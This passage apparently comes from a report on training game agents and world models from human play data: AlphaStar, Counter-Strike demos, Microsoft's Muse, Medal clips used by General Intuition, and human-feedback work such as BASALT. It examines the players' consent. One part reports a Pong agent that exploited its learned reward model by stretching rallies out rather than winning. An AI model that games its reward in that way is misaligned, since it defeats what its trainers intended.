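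After 44 days the three main agents had ratings between 5,835 and 6,275, above 99.8% of ranked players. The human replays still influenced the agents in this stage. Training penalised them for moving away from the cloned policy, much as OpenAI later did with its Minecraft agent. In some matches it also rewarded them for following a build order from a human game, which is the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units.

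Vinyals and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, with one map and one of the game's three races, to measure how much each use of the replays contributed. They rated programs on a scale where one that never acts is rated zero, and the game's own "Very Easy" and "Elite" opponents are rated 418 and 603.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
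| The same, with the penalty for leaving that policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders as well | 1,540 |

Agents trained by self-play without human data couldn't beat the easiest built-in opponent. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, so it has little reason to keep using them until they become effective. Human games show that the strategy exists. Agents that started from the imitation policy and then practised scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone, and most of the later improvement came from keeping them close to human play during practice. The experiment was too short to show what a much longer run without human data would have achieved.

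In a later DeepMind project, *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained agents on replays of 1.4 million games, over 30 years of play, without any self-play. The policy received the player's rating as an input, as Maia-2 does, and the researchers set it to the maximum when the agent played. The best agents also learned from the recorded results to predict which situations lead to a win, and used those predictions to choose better actions. These agents beat the earlier AlphaStar clone in 90% of games. Archives that record who won can therefore be used for more than copying players, although the agents still fell well short of what AlphaStar had achieved through self-play.

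### Professional Counter-Strike

Developers need first-person video for agents that act on what they see, but StarCraft replays and chess games contain none. Counter-Strike, a shooting game between two teams of five, saves matches in files called demos, which record where every player was, where they were looking and which buttons they held down. The game can replay a demo from any player's point of view, which provides the first-person video.

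Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EgoCS-400K*, downloaded demos of more than 1,000 professional matches from HLTV, a site that covers the sport. A match consists of many short rounds, and the researchers made a separate video for each player in each round:

40,000 rounds × 10 players = 400,000 videos

400,000 videos × 90 seconds = 36 million seconds = 10,000 hours

Each set of ten videos shows the same round, so the 10,000 hours cover only about 1,000 hours of matches. The ten players did different things, and each video has its own action labels, but the dataset contains far less variety in tactics and situations than 10,000 hours of separate matches would.

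Guo and colleagues take button presses straight from the file but have to calculate mouse movements from changes in the direction the player is facing. If a player looks at 179 degrees and then at −179, the software records a turn of 2 degrees. This calculation gives how far the view moved, which is probably what an agent needs, but not how far the hand moved, because players set their mice to different sensitivities.

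Guo and colleagues intend the dataset mainly for world models and report no agent trained on it. Another group could use it for behaviour cloning, which would mean copying some of the best players in the world. This makes sense if the aim is to win. In StarCraft II, extra training on top players' wins raised AlphaStar's success rate against the built-in Elite opponent from 87% to 96% in one match-up.

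Professionals are a poor guide to how everyone else plays. Maia's 1900 network was clearly worse than the 1100 network at predicting weaker players, and the skill gap between a Counter-Strike professional and a casual player is probably much wider. An agent trained on professional matches to play alongside beginners would have few examples of what beginners do. Professionals also seldom get lost or stuck against a wall, so the videos rarely show how players recover from such mistakes. Ordinary players experiment, fool around and help strangers learn the map, but people who play for prize money have good reason to avoid this. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded behaviour is mostly combat and includes little social interaction.

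### Who gave permission

Lichess has the most open terms, releasing its games under CC0, a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose without asking or giving credit. It reports that researchers have written over 200 academic papers with its data and that Google DeepMind trained a chess AI on its games. The database page lists Maia among related projects, so players can find out that their games are used to train AI, but it doesn't mention asking them whether they agree. Lichess' *Privacy Policy* bases the site's handling of account information on the terms of service that players accept when they join.

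Blizzard sets more conditions, but they apply to developers. To open a replay pack, a developer must type the password "iagreetotheeula", which Blizzard treats as agreement to its AI and Machine Learning License. The licence, reproduced in *Datasheet* (Białecki, Jakubowska and colleagues, 2022), allows AI testing, machine learning and related research, and lets developers use the resulting data internally even if they eventually hope to make money from it. The players instead accepted the ordinary licence agreement for Blizzard's games, which gives Blizzard the right to collect "non personal data" from their connection.

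AlphaStar played only against people who had opted in to DeepMind's experiment, as most players on the ladder did. Vinyals and colleagues describe no such choice for the people whose replays DeepMind used to train it.

Researchers usually justify using professional matches by saying that the files were already public. Guo and colleagues don't discuss a licence for the Counter-Strike demos or the players' consent. Białecki and colleagues, who collected 17,930 StarCraft II tournament replays, completed a standard questionnaire about their dataset. They answered "Not applicable" to whether the players had been notified and whether they had consented, on the grounds that tournament organisers had already collected the data. They also confirmed that readers could identify players by their nicknames. Professionals expect fans and rivals to study their matches, but they may not have expected a company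 to train an agent on them. Whether the law requires their consent is a separate question.

Removing names may not fully protect players' identities. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model can reliably identify chess players from a few of their games. A StarCraft II replay records thousands of timed commands, which may be at least as distinctive as a few dozen chess moves.

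## Matches recorded by a game studio in Bleeding Edge and Microsoft's Muse

Ninja Theory, a British studio owned by Microsoft, kept matches from its online game Bleeding Edge on its own servers and shared them with one partner. Blizzard, by contrast, released StarCraft II replays to any developer who accepted its licence, and the Counter-Strike demos came from a public website. In Bleeding Edge, released in March 2020, two teams of four fight in an arena, and each player controls one of 13 characters with different powers.

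Few people played Bleeding Edge, and Ninja Theory stopped updating it within a year, according to Engadget's *Microsoft trained an AI model on a game no one played*. But Microsoft Research used the recorded matches to train Muse, whose technical name is the World and Human Action Model (WHAM), and announced it in February 2025. Muse can generate video of the game, a player's controller inputs, or both.

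### From the game's servers to a dataset

Bleeding Edge's servers saved each match as a replay file. According to *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), the file held the game's internal state and every player's controller actions. Players could watch their old matches for fun or to improve, and the recordings were also meant to support research. Microsoft Research has a laboratory in Cambridge, where Ninja Theory is based, and the two had worked together for years. Under their data-sharing agreement, Ninja Theory owns the recordings and Microsoft Research may use them only for research.

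Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues (2025), in *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation*, describe what the researchers extracted. The matches took place between September 2020 and October 2022. The researchers turned the replays into videos of 300 by 180 pixels, stored the controller actions alongside, and used the game's own clock to keep the two in step. They dropped faulty recordings and players who had been inactive. With eight players in a match, the total comes to

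60,986 matches × 8 players ≈ 488,000 recordings

The paper rounds this to 500,000 and puts the total at more than seven years of play. As with the Counter-Strike videos, the recordings overlap, so they cover only about one year of matches.

For training, the researchers kept ten frames a second, which left about 1.4 billion frames, each paired with a controller action. (At that rate 1.4 billion frames last about four and a half years, so the paper's two totals don't quite agree.)

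To anonymise the data, the researchers removed each player's Xbox user ID, the only identifying information the paper names. The recordings still show how each person plays, which might identify them, as it can in chess, but Kanervisto and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Turning play into a sequence

Muse is built on a transformer, the kind of neural network that language models use to predict the next piece of text. To apply it to a game, the researchers first had to turn the gameplay into tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list.

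One network, the encoder, compresses each picture into 540 tokens, chosen from a list of 16,384. A matching decoder turns such tokens back into a picture. The controller needs only 16 tokens: one for each of its 12 buttons, and one for each of the four directions of stick movement (left–right and up–down on two sticks), which the researchers divided into 11 positions. A tenth of a second of play therefore takes up

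540 + 16 = 556 tokens

The sequence alternates between pictures and actions, and the transformer learns to predict each token from those before it. Its context covers ten steps, or one second. Training uses the same loss as behaviour cloning, but applies it to the pictures as well as the actions.

After training, a user can supply some of the tokens and let Muse generate the others:

| What the user supplies | What Muse generates | Role |
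|---|---|---|
| An opening second, then controller actions | The pictures that follow | World model |
| Pictures from the real game | The actions a player might take | Policy |
| An opening second only | Both | An imagined player in an imagined game |

In principle, the same network can be both an agent and the world it acts in. Kanervisto and colleagues presented it as a tool for game designers and didn't report how well it plays the real game. Other researchers have used Bleeding Edge recordings more directly for agents. *Adapting a World Model for Trajectory Following in a 3D Game* (2025), for example, tested agents that try to follow a given path through two of the game's maps.

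### Consistency, diversity and persistency

Microsoft's researchers interviewed 27 people from eight game studios about what they would need from a model that generates gameplay. The researchers settled on three requirements: generated play should obey the game's rules, vary as much as human play, and keep any changes a designer makes.

The researchers tested the first of these, consistency, on 1,024 ten-second recordings that Muse hadn't seen in training. They gave Muse the first second of each recording and all the player's actions, and Muse generated the rest of the video. They compared the generated videos with the real ones using Fréchet Video Distance. For this metric, a separate network summarises each video as a list of numbers, and the score measures how far apart the two sets of summaries are, so lower is better. Larger versions of Muse generally scored better, and the largest,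 with 1.6 billion parameters, could generate coherent play for two minutes.

The score does not measure whether individual game rules are followed, such as whether a blow removes the right amount of health. Two people examined 300 generated frames at three stages of training to see whether the score matched human judgement. They found fewer faults, such as walls that changed shape or characters that did not respond to the controller, as the score improved. The frames came from only three sequences, so the comparison gives limited support for using the score.

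For diversity, Muse generated both pictures and actions, and the researchers compared its actions with those of people. They wrote each action as 16 numbers and calculated the Wasserstein distance:

W = min Σ π(x, y) ‖x − y‖

Here x is a human action, y is a generated one, and π is a way of matching human actions with generated ones. W is the average difference under the best possible matching. Random button presses scored 5.3. Muse's score was close to the distance between two samples of human actions, which is the best score one could expect.

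This test pools actions from all moments of play, so a model that jumped as often as people do, but at the wrong times, could still do well. The test shows that Muse has learned the overall mix of human inputs, but not that it responds to each situation in the range of ways people would.

The largest model also did slightly worse here than one about half its size. A likely reason is that only 16 of its 556 tokens per step describe actions, so training mostly rewarded accurate images. When the researchers gave errors in the action tokens ten times as much weight, the model's actions became more like the players'.

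In the third test, of what the paper calls persistency, the researchers edited a scene to add a power cell (an item that players collect), another character or a jumppad, which throws players into the air. Muse then generated one second of video, and people who didn't know how many edited frames it had received judged whether the addition was still there.

| Edited frames supplied | Power cell | Character | Jumppad |
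|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 45% | 58% |
| 5 | 86% | 85% | 98% |

Supplying ten edited frames gave no substantial further improvement. Muse kept jumppads even in places where the real game has none, so it wasn't simply reproducing the map. But the researchers chose scenes with little movement, and all three additions were already common in the game. The test provides little evidence about whether Muse could handle additions that no player has ever encountered, which a designer would also want to make.

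### A faster model and a smaller dataset

Microsoft published two trained versions of Muse, the short test recordings and a program for trying the model out. The original model was too slow to play because it had to predict the 540 tokens of each picture one after another. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (Stevenson, Bignell and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a version called WHAM-RT that drafts all 540 at once. A smaller network then revises the draft in five rounds. In the first round it hides 55% of the tokens and predicts them again from the rest, then 44% in the second, and so on down to 11%.

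WHAM-RT produces 17 frames a second, 79 times as many as the original, which took nearly five seconds per frame. Its picture quality is somewhat lower. Six expert raters compared pairs of clips without knowing which model had made them. They preferred the original in 80 of 180 comparisons and WHAM-RT in 36, and saw no difference in the other 64.

Stevenson and colleagues also trained WHAM-RT on 28 hours of play instead of about a year, using one map and one character. Players spend much of their time near the starting points and in the corridors leading out of them, so a random selection would have included many similar scenes. The researchers divided the map into a grid, chose 1,000 positions spread across it, and took the next 100 seconds of play from each.

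After 900 generated frames, or a minute and a half, this model had a Fréchet Video Distance of 298.5, compared with 488.5 for WHAM-RT trained on the full year. A model trained on a random 28 hours did just as well on that measure, at 297.7, but the model trained on the selected hours reproduced more of the variety in real play.

The comparison favoured the model trained on the selected 28 hours, because the test used the one character it had learned, while the full-year model had to cover all 13. Stevenson and colleagues also reused Muse's original encoder, which had already learned from the large dataset how to represent the game's images. A studio with 28 hours of a different game would still need an encoder for that game.

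Phil Spencer, then head of Microsoft's games business, suggested that a model could learn old games from footage and keep them playable without the original hardware or software. Push Square (2025) reported that an expert named Cook called this "idiotic", because even years of footage won't contain everything in a game or everything a player might do. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, similarly says in NYU's *Are AI-generated video games really on the horizon?* that such simulations tend to go wrong in situations far from those recorded. Stevenson and colleagues' data supports both objections, since some hard-to-reach places on the map may appear only once in the whole year of play.

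In 2025 Microsoft was also building a playable model from other games by its own studios. Dom Matthews, the head of Ninja Theory, told Windows Central that his studio wouldn't put AI-generated content in its games but was interested in tools that help develop ideas faster (*Microsoft is using a long-forgotten Xbox game for a new generative AI*).

### What the players accepted

Players had to accept a licence agreement before their first match. It appeared in a pop-up when they first logged in, according to *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (2024), another Microsoft paper that used the recordings. Neither Kanervisto and colleagues nor Microsoft Research's *Introducing Muse* quotes the clause about recording. Engadget describes the clause as permission to record the games people played online.

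A player who lets a game record their matches has not obviously agreed to have a model trained on them. Bleeding Edge players in 2020 could have expected the recording, since the game let them watch their old matches. Those who followed AI might also have guessed that researchers would study the files, because DeepMind had trained AlphaStar on StarCraft II replays in 2019.

A model that generates the game itself was much harder to foresee. Researchers had built early versions for simpler games, but Microsoft Research dates its own idea to December 2022, when the success of ChatGPT prompted the team to ask what a transformer could learn from its store of human play. The last recordings in the dataset were made two months earlier, so players can't have agreed to Muse in particular. At most they agreed to a broader category of use that includes it. Whether they did depends on how the agreement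 described research, which is unclear from the published accounts.

Microsoft Research writes that Bleeding Edge recorded matches "if the player agrees" to the licence agreement. That agreement covered the whole game, not just recording, and every match took place online, so a player who declined would have had to give up a game they might already have paid for. Microsoft's accounts mention no setting for playing unrecorded. MineRL's volunteers were in a better position because they could play Minecraft on another server if they disliked the terms.

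Giving players a separate choice would have caused some difficulty, because each replay contains all eight players. Ninja Theory could have withheld every match that included someone who refused, but this would have made the dataset smaller.

Microsoft Research says it worked with Ninja Theory and Microsoft's compliance teams to make sure the data was collected ethically and used responsibly. An ethics board approved the research. Microsoft also kept the full dataset private after an internal assessment raised concerns about publishing play from a game that people might still be playing. OpenAI and NVIDIA reported no comparable agreement with the people whose web videos they used.

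Most of these measures protect players' privacy but do little to show that players understood what they were accepting. The 27 game developers interviewed for the Nature paper gave informed consent, and Microsoft thanked them with a £40 voucher or invitations to technical talks. For the players, Kanervisto and colleagues mention only the licence agreement. Stevenson and colleagues later wrote that Ninja Theory's data was collected "with the players' consent", without describing any further step. Some of those players may have been teenagers, as Xbox's *Bleeding Edge* page rates the game for ages 13 and up.

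Public criticism of Muse at first concerned jobs more than data. In *Microsoft's divisive new gaming AI uses years of players' gameplay data*, Totilo (2025) noted that game developers had reacted with hostility, many of them fearing for their jobs. He wrote that he hadn't seen people discuss whose data had trained the model, and told readers they might have helped train it by playing an Xbox game a few years earlier.

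A player who found out this way could do little about it, because Microsoft had already trained and published the model. Removing the user IDs had protected players' privacy but also made it harder to find one person's matches in the training data and delete them.

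## Clips uploaded by players to Medal and used by General Intuition

Bleeding Edge's servers saved whole matches, including the dull stretches. Many players also save short videos, or clips, of moments they want to keep or show to friends, and Medal is one of the most popular apps for this. General Intuition, which shares a parent company with Medal, trains agents on these clips and has used one of its models to steer a four-legged robot.

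### Medal's users and clips

Medal is free on PC and mobile. Players can save clips themselves, and in games such as Fortnite, Valorant and Counter-Strike, Medal can also detect certain events and clip them automatically. Players can then upload their clips to Medal, and many clips also end up on TikTok, Discord or YouTube.

The published figures on Medal's size all come from the company or its founder, Pim de Witte, who now also runs General Intuition. He gave the first in October 2025, in GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $133.7M in record deal*. The December figures come from the notes to a Latent Space podcast interview, *World Models & General Intuition*, and the next ones from an undated Medal post that links to interviews about General Intuition. The last two rows come from GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models* and Takahashi (2026),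 *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models*.

| Date | Monthly users | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 10 million | hundreds of millions a month |
| December 2025 | 12 million | 3.8 billion in total |
| Undated, probably around the end of 2025 | over 15 million | over 2.5 billion captured a year |
| June 2026 | over 17 million | "billions" |
| September 2026 | not given | on track for 3 billion uploads a year |

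The clip figures don't all count the same thing, because players can capture clips without uploading them. Three billion uploads a year from 17 million users would average about 15 per user each month. If the average clip lasted 30 seconds, a year's uploads would contain 25 million hours of play, over 600 times as much as NitroGen's final dataset. They would also come from millions of people, compared with 818 for NitroGen's videos.

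### From the OpenAI offer to General Intuition

In mid-2024 de Witte asked several AI labs if they wanted to train agents on Medal's clips. He told Sources' *A new bet on what comes after LLMs* that several of them quickly offered to buy the company. He was interested at first because, he later said, he hadn't understood how valuable the clips were.

OpenAI reportedly offered $500 million for Medal in late 2024, equal to 14% of OpenAI's revenue that year. The $500 million figure comes from one unnamed person quoted in The Information's *Why OpenAI Offered to Pay $500 Million For A Startup With Videogame Data* (2025). OpenAI, Medal and General Intuition all declined to comment. The Information reported that the deal fell through, while The Next Web's *General Intuition is raising $300 million to train AI agents* (2026) reports that de Witte turned it down.

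The new lab had started work in January 2025. Medal's leaders decided against a sale and reorganised the ownership so that investors who wanted to leave could sell their shares to the venture capital firms General Catalyst and Khosla Ventures. General Intuition then announced its launch in October 2025 with $133.7 million in new funding. De Witte's co-founders included Eloi Alonso, Adam Jelley and Vincent Micheli, researchers known for their work on world models. Alonso and Micheli had helped develop DIAMOND, which generates the next picture directly, without first turning it into tokens as Muse does.

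Two more funding rounds followed within a year:

| Announced | Amount raised | Valuation | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $133.7 million | not given | $133.7 million |
| June 2026 | $320 million | $2.3 billion | $454 million |
| September 2026 | $220 million | $6.2 billion | over $650 million |

Pascoe (2026) reported in *Dutch AI firm General Intuition raises $320 million in new round* that investors had completed the second round in January 2026, five months before it became public. The valuation therefore nearly tripled in about eight months. In June the company had 25 employees, and de Witte said it needed the money partly to rent processors.

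Many reports describe General Intuition as a spin-out from Medal, but GamesBeat wrote in June 2026 that the two companies instead operate under a shared parent. General Intuition's close ties to Medal give it a steady supply of new clips, which an outside developer would have to buy or collect from the web.

General Intuition's main product is a policy that receives video frames and outputs actions. It also builds world models, mostly for its agents to practise in. Its first customers include game developers and robotics companies, which access the models over the internet.

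### What Medal records

A clip is most useful for behaviour cloning if it comes with the player's actions. In a technical post about its overlay features, Medal describes two ways the app handles these actions.

Software on the player's computer turns each key or button press into a verb such as "jump" or "rudder-left", then discards the original press. Medal uses the verbs to count a player's actions per minute and to bookmark busy moments. A complete log of someone's keyboard would include their passwords and private messages, so the app ignores text fields, chat and strings of numbers, and stops recording when the player switches to another window.

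In the second, the app draws an input overlay and makes it part of the video. Medal's *Video Overlays*, a help page updated in November 2026, explains that the overlay is optional and shows key presses and mouse clicks in real time. Players can't hide it in Medal's editor after recording.

Medal writes that it never stores or transmits "raw key data". That may be true of a separate log of keys, but a clip with an overlay shows which keys the player pressed, and software can read them, as NitroGen's did. In its post about General Intuition, Medal says that the models use data generated from "uploaded clips and controller overlays", and that the actions are descriptions such as "Player moved forward", not raw key presses. News reports that describe the data as exact button presses could therefore be right about clips with an overlay, even if Medal keeps no such record for other clips.

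It is also unclear how many clips have actions attached. Latent Space refers to 3.8 billion "action-labeled" clips, but Medal launched its overlays and action counts years after people began uploading, so General Intuition may have inferred many of the labels from the video, as OpenAI did with Minecraft. Neither company says what proportion of the labels were recorded rather than inferred, or how accurate the labels are.

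Verbs have one advantage over key presses as training data: "jump" means the same thing whichever button a player has assigned to it. But a verb such as "rudder-left" doesn't show how far the player turned. De Witte told GamesBeat that mouse movement is especially valuable because it resembles eye movement. Medal doesn't explain in its posts whether the app records mouse movement or General Intuition estimates it from how the picture shifts.

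### Which moments players save

People save a clip when something striking has happened, such as a narrow win or a spectacular crash. General Intuition presents this as a strength. De Witte calls the clips an "episodic memory" of simulation, comparing them to the way people remember notable events better than ordinary days. Rare events are hard to collect in the real world. He wrote on LinkedIn that more simulated accidents appear on Medal in a day than happen in the whole United States, and that this helps the models handle events that are hard to predict.

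This argument has some merit. A car company can't ask its drivers to crash, and a random hour of driving would probably contain no accident. Other developers have also found that ordinary play contains a lot of repetition. OpenAI and NVIDIA deleted idle footage, and Microsoft's researchers got more variety from selected hours of Bleeding Edge than from random ones. But Microsoft's researchers selected positions spread across the map, whereas Medal's users select for excitement.

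A dataset of highlights may leave out ordinary behaviour. An agent in a real match also has to walk between fights, wait for teammates and find its way back when it gets lost. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), which describes an open model for playing 3D games, names distributional shift as one of two fundamental problems with behaviour cloning. Distributional shift occurs when an agent meets situations unlike its training data, and training on highlights could make it worse.

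Clips do contain some routine play, because a video of a fight may begin with several seconds of walking towards it. With billions of clips, those seconds add up to a great deal of walking. The total amount of routine play may therefore matter less than how the players' choice of clips changes the actions that the policy learns. A policy trained on saved clips learns

p(a | o, saved) = p(a | o) × p(saved | o, a) / p(saved | o)

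Here p(a | o) is how often players take action a in situation o, and p(saved | o, a) is how often they save a clip when they do. Suppose 10,000 players reach a ledge from which they can either take the stairs or try a difficult jump, and that they save one jump in ten but only one trip down the stairs in a thousand:

| | Players | Clips saved |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 1,000 | 100 |
| Stairs | 9,000 | 9 |

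10% of the players jumped, but 92% of the clips show a jump, so a policy cloned from the clips will jump 92% of the time. Collecting a hundred times as many clips would not change that percentage. If players also save successful jumps more often than failed ones, a world model trained on the clips will overestimate the chance of landing safely.

These numbers are invented, and the real saving rates are unknown. If General Intuition could measure the rates, it could correct for them by weighting each clip by 1 / p(saved | o, a). Each stairs clip would then count a hundred times as much as each jump clip, which would restore the original proportions. The correction works poorly when very few clips show the ordinary choice, and not at all when none do. It also requires some complete recordings, to show how often players do things they don't save.

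GamesBeat asked de Witte whether the data was skewed because players upload their victories and leave out their worst matches. He called this a shallow criticism and said the company has access to all sorts of data, including action data from games. He added that it is better to start with a very large dataset and improve it than to start with a small one. His answer doesn't show that highlights train better agents than whole sessions, though starting with a large dataset is a reasonable way to build a product. He cited no direct test, such as training one policy on highlights and another on the same number of hours of continuous play, then comparing them on both ordinary and dramatic tasks.

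General Intuition has also set up a platform called Nerve, which pays people to play specific games, according to a draft of the company's *Nerve Privacy Policy* (2026). The company can therefore fill gaps in the clips by requesting the kinds of play that Medal's users seldom save. Nerve's users can also earn money by operating robots remotely and giving feedback on the company's models.

Agents could also practise from the clips. Latent Space's notes describe a plan to move from imitation to reinforcement learning by using world models and "negative events". In principle, a world model could start from the frames just before a crash and let an agent try different actions to learn which ones avoid it. The agent would no longer depend on what the original player did, though the world model may predict poorly for actions that few people recorded.

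### Unseen games and a robot

When General Intuition began offering its models to customers in September 2026, de Witte wrote that the models could act in real time in environments they had never seen. The podcast's hosts had watched a demonstration of the company's game agents in December 2025. The agents received only the frames on the screen, not the game's data on where opponents were. According to the podcast notes, the agents could navigate, hide and look around corners, and sometimes played better than people.

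The company chose what the hosts saw. The hosts' notes don't include success rates, a list of the games, or an explanation of how the company made sure that an "unseen" game was absent from billions of clips. This is hard to do because Medal can record any PC game and a new game may closely resemble an old one. *NitroGen*'s test with a game left out of the training data is firmer evidence, though about a weaker agent.

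The company also reports that its models work outside games. According to the podcast notes, it first moved from simple arcade-style games to realistic ones, then had the model predict actions for real-world video, and finally moved to a robot. Silicon Canals reports that General Intuition took a model trained entirely on games and fine-tuned it on eight minutes of real-world robot data. The model then controlled a four-legged robot in an office, using only the robot's front camera, while people walked through and introduced new objects.

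Eight minutes of data would provide only 4,800 examples at ten decisions a second, while ZETA, the Grand Theft Auto agent, learned from about 72 million. A policy trained from scratch would be unlikely to learn to recognise people and furniture from so few examples, so the model probably did learn something useful from games.

How much this helped depends on what the model had to control. Latent Space lists "controller-based robots", which a person can steer with a gamepad, among the company's first intended uses. If the office robot was one of these, its own software may have moved the legs and kept it balanced while the model chose a direction and speed. That would be close to steering a character in a game, and much easier than learning to walk.

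General Intuition ran the demonstration itself, and Silicon Canals gives no measurements of the robot's performance. To judge it, an outside researcher would need to know how many runs the company made, how often the robot hit something or needed help, and whether it was trying to reach a particular place. The most informative comparison, like the one in *NitroGen*, would be with an identical network trained on the same eight minutes but not on games.

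The company's other public project, MIRA, is a playable world model of the car-football game Rocket League. It was trained on gameplay by bots, so it provides little evidence about Medal's clips.

### The AI Research and Development switch

Medal has a setting called AI Research and Development. While it is on, Medal "may use your uploaded clips and associated metadata" to develop automated systems, according to *Opt-Out of AI Training*, a Medal help page updated in October 2026. Metadata is information about a clip, such as which game it shows. Users can turn the setting off at any time, and their choice applies to both the desktop app and the website. Twitch, the live-streaming site, has a similar setting.

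The help page doesn't state the default, but its title and instructions only cover turning the setting off, which strongly suggests that it starts on. In its post about General Intuition, Medal tells users that they can "opt in or out at any time", but also that they can turn the feature off "with no downsides". This too implies that the setting is on by default, which would make it an opt-out.

Medal users who opt out can keep using the service, so they have a better choice than Bleeding Edge's players had. But the opt-out only protects people who know about it. Medal used to keep the switch several levels down in its privacy settings, and has since moved it to a page called Medal AI, where users are more likely to notice it. Medal hasn't published how many users have opted out.

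Medal's explanation of the research has also changed. The technical post that introduced the overlays, published by December 2025, told users how to opt out of research and development. Its examples of research were checking speedruns, catching cheats and reducing delays in games. It didn't mention robots or General Intuition, so a user who read only that post would have had little reason to expect that their clips might help train a robot. The later post names General Intuition and mentions navigation systems and safer driving, alongside new Medal features such as automatic captions and better trimming.

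According to Sacra's investor analysis *Consent Shifts Threaten Data Moat*, Medal's privacy policy allows the company to share clips, metadata and derived data for AI development and model training. Derived data could include the verbs and anything software reads from an overlay. Sacra also reports that Medal and General Intuition are joint controllers, which under European data protection law means they share responsibility for how they use personal data. Sacra adds that General Intuition's advantage over competitors depends partly on users' permission and could shrink if many users withdrew it.

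The person who uploads a clip controls the switch, but clips of online matches also show opponents and teammates and may include their voices. Some users add a webcam picture of themselves. In its explanation of the switch, Medal refers to uploaded clips in general and describes no separate choice for voices, faces or other players.

Medal promises that opting out "will remove all of your past data". It doesn't say from where, but presumably means from the data available for AI research, since users who opt out can keep their clips on Medal. The help page about the opt-out switch includes neither this promise nor a deadline for the removal.

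Users can also ask Medal to delete their personal data. Medal's *Privacy Requests (DSAR)*, updated in March 2026, gives a target response time of 30 days, or 60 for complicated requests. Deletion may require closing the account, and Medal may keep some data for legal, security or fraud-prevention reasons. Depending on where they live, users may also have a right to object to particular uses of their data.

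None of these pages mentions models that General Intuition has already trained. Removing a clip from a dataset keeps it out of future training but doesn't change existing models, whose parameters training has already adjusted using the clip. The surest way to remove its influence would be to retrain the model without it, and Medal doesn't promise that this will happen.

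## People hired to play, instruct and judge in BASALT and SIMA

A developer who hires players can specify the game, the task and when to stop, and can pay other people to judge how well an agent does. Medal's users, by contrast, choose what to attempt and which moments to save. Hired players have produced far fewer recordings than Medal's users, but each recording can come with a statement of what the player was meant to achieve.

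### Comparing clips of Atari games and simulated robots

The best-known early experiments used people only as judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them the score. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked better.

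The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, using the logistic formula for comparisons described earlier, and used reinforcement learning to train the agent to earn high predicted scores. As the agent improved, people compared some of its new clips, and the reward model learned from their answers. To save people's time, the researchers trained several copies of the reward model and mostly asked about pairs on which the copies' predictions differed.

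The contractors read a sentence or two about each task and took three to five seconds to make each comparison. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Writing a formula that rewards only a good backflip would probably have taken longer.

The Atari results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human comparisons did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the real score. The score rises only when the player overtakes a car, which an untrained agent hardly ever does, whereas people also gave credit for getting close. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of a second or two from that game are hard to judge.

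The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. One agent trained this way to play the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips hadn't included such rallies, so people's comparisons hadn't trained the reward model to score them low.

### BASALT's tasks without a score

Christiano and colleagues could check their Atari agents against the games' own scores, but many things people do in games have no score, such as building a house in Minecraft. A program can count the blocks an agent places, but an agent trained to raise that count gets no reward for arranging them into a house.

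*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) set four Minecraft tasks that the organisers expected to be hard to capture in a reward function. Competitors received a short English description of each task and a set of human demonstrations. People then judged the finished agents using the same descriptions. The competition ran in 2021 and 2022.

The organisers later published the 2022 demonstrations and judgements as the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, or BEDD. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, give these averages for the demonstrations:

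| Task | What the player had to do | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | Get inside a natural cave without digging down to it | 60 seconds |
| Waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then look at it from a good angle | 84 seconds |
| Animal pen | Fence in at least two animals of one type beside a village house | 119 seconds |
| Village house | Build a house in the style of the village without harming the village | 391 seconds |

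Twenty contractors, helped by three members of the BASALT team, recorded 361 hours of play in 13,928 videos. The videos contain 26 million frames, each paired with the player's keyboard and mouse input. The contractors had all recorded Minecraft data before, so they knew the software and were used to following written instructions.

Players building a house received suitable materials and had a 12-minute limit. The organisers told them not to copy an existing house exactly, because slight variations on the village's style were more useful. They also explained that harm included attacking villagers, damaging houses or taking animals from existing pens. At the end, players had to turn around slowly so that the video showed all the walls and the roof.

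Milani and colleagues report that 95% of the demonstrations were successful, but they count a demonstration as a success if the player chose to end it, instead of dying or running out of time. The figure therefore shows how often players thought they had finished. The researchers didn't check every video, but they looked for oddities and found some. In the cave task, one player made stone tools instead of looking for a cave. Another found a cave in 67 separate recordings but kept exploring it and looking for others instead of ending the recording. A third finished a waterfall and stared at it for three minutes until time ran out. Milani and colleagues estimate that such cases make up less than 1% of the dataset.

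### How judges ranked the agents

To evaluate the 2022 BASALT entries, the organisers recruited 65 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a Minecraft quiz. For each comparison, a worker saw the task description and two videos that began at the same place in the same world. The worker answered specific questions, such as which house better matched the village and which player seemed more human, then chose the better player overall and wrote at least 100 characters explaining why. The workers made 3,049 comparisons in 273 hours.

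One comparison shows only which of two agents did better in a particular pair of videos. To combine them into a ranking, the organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft researchers developed for online games. It stores an estimate of each agent's skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. The predicted chance that agent A beats agent B is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

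where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β measures how much an agent's performance varies between attempts. Suppose A has a skill of 27 and B has 23, β is 4.2 and both uncertainties are 2. The formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. With uncertainties of 8 it gives only 62%, since the ratings themselves could easily be wrong.

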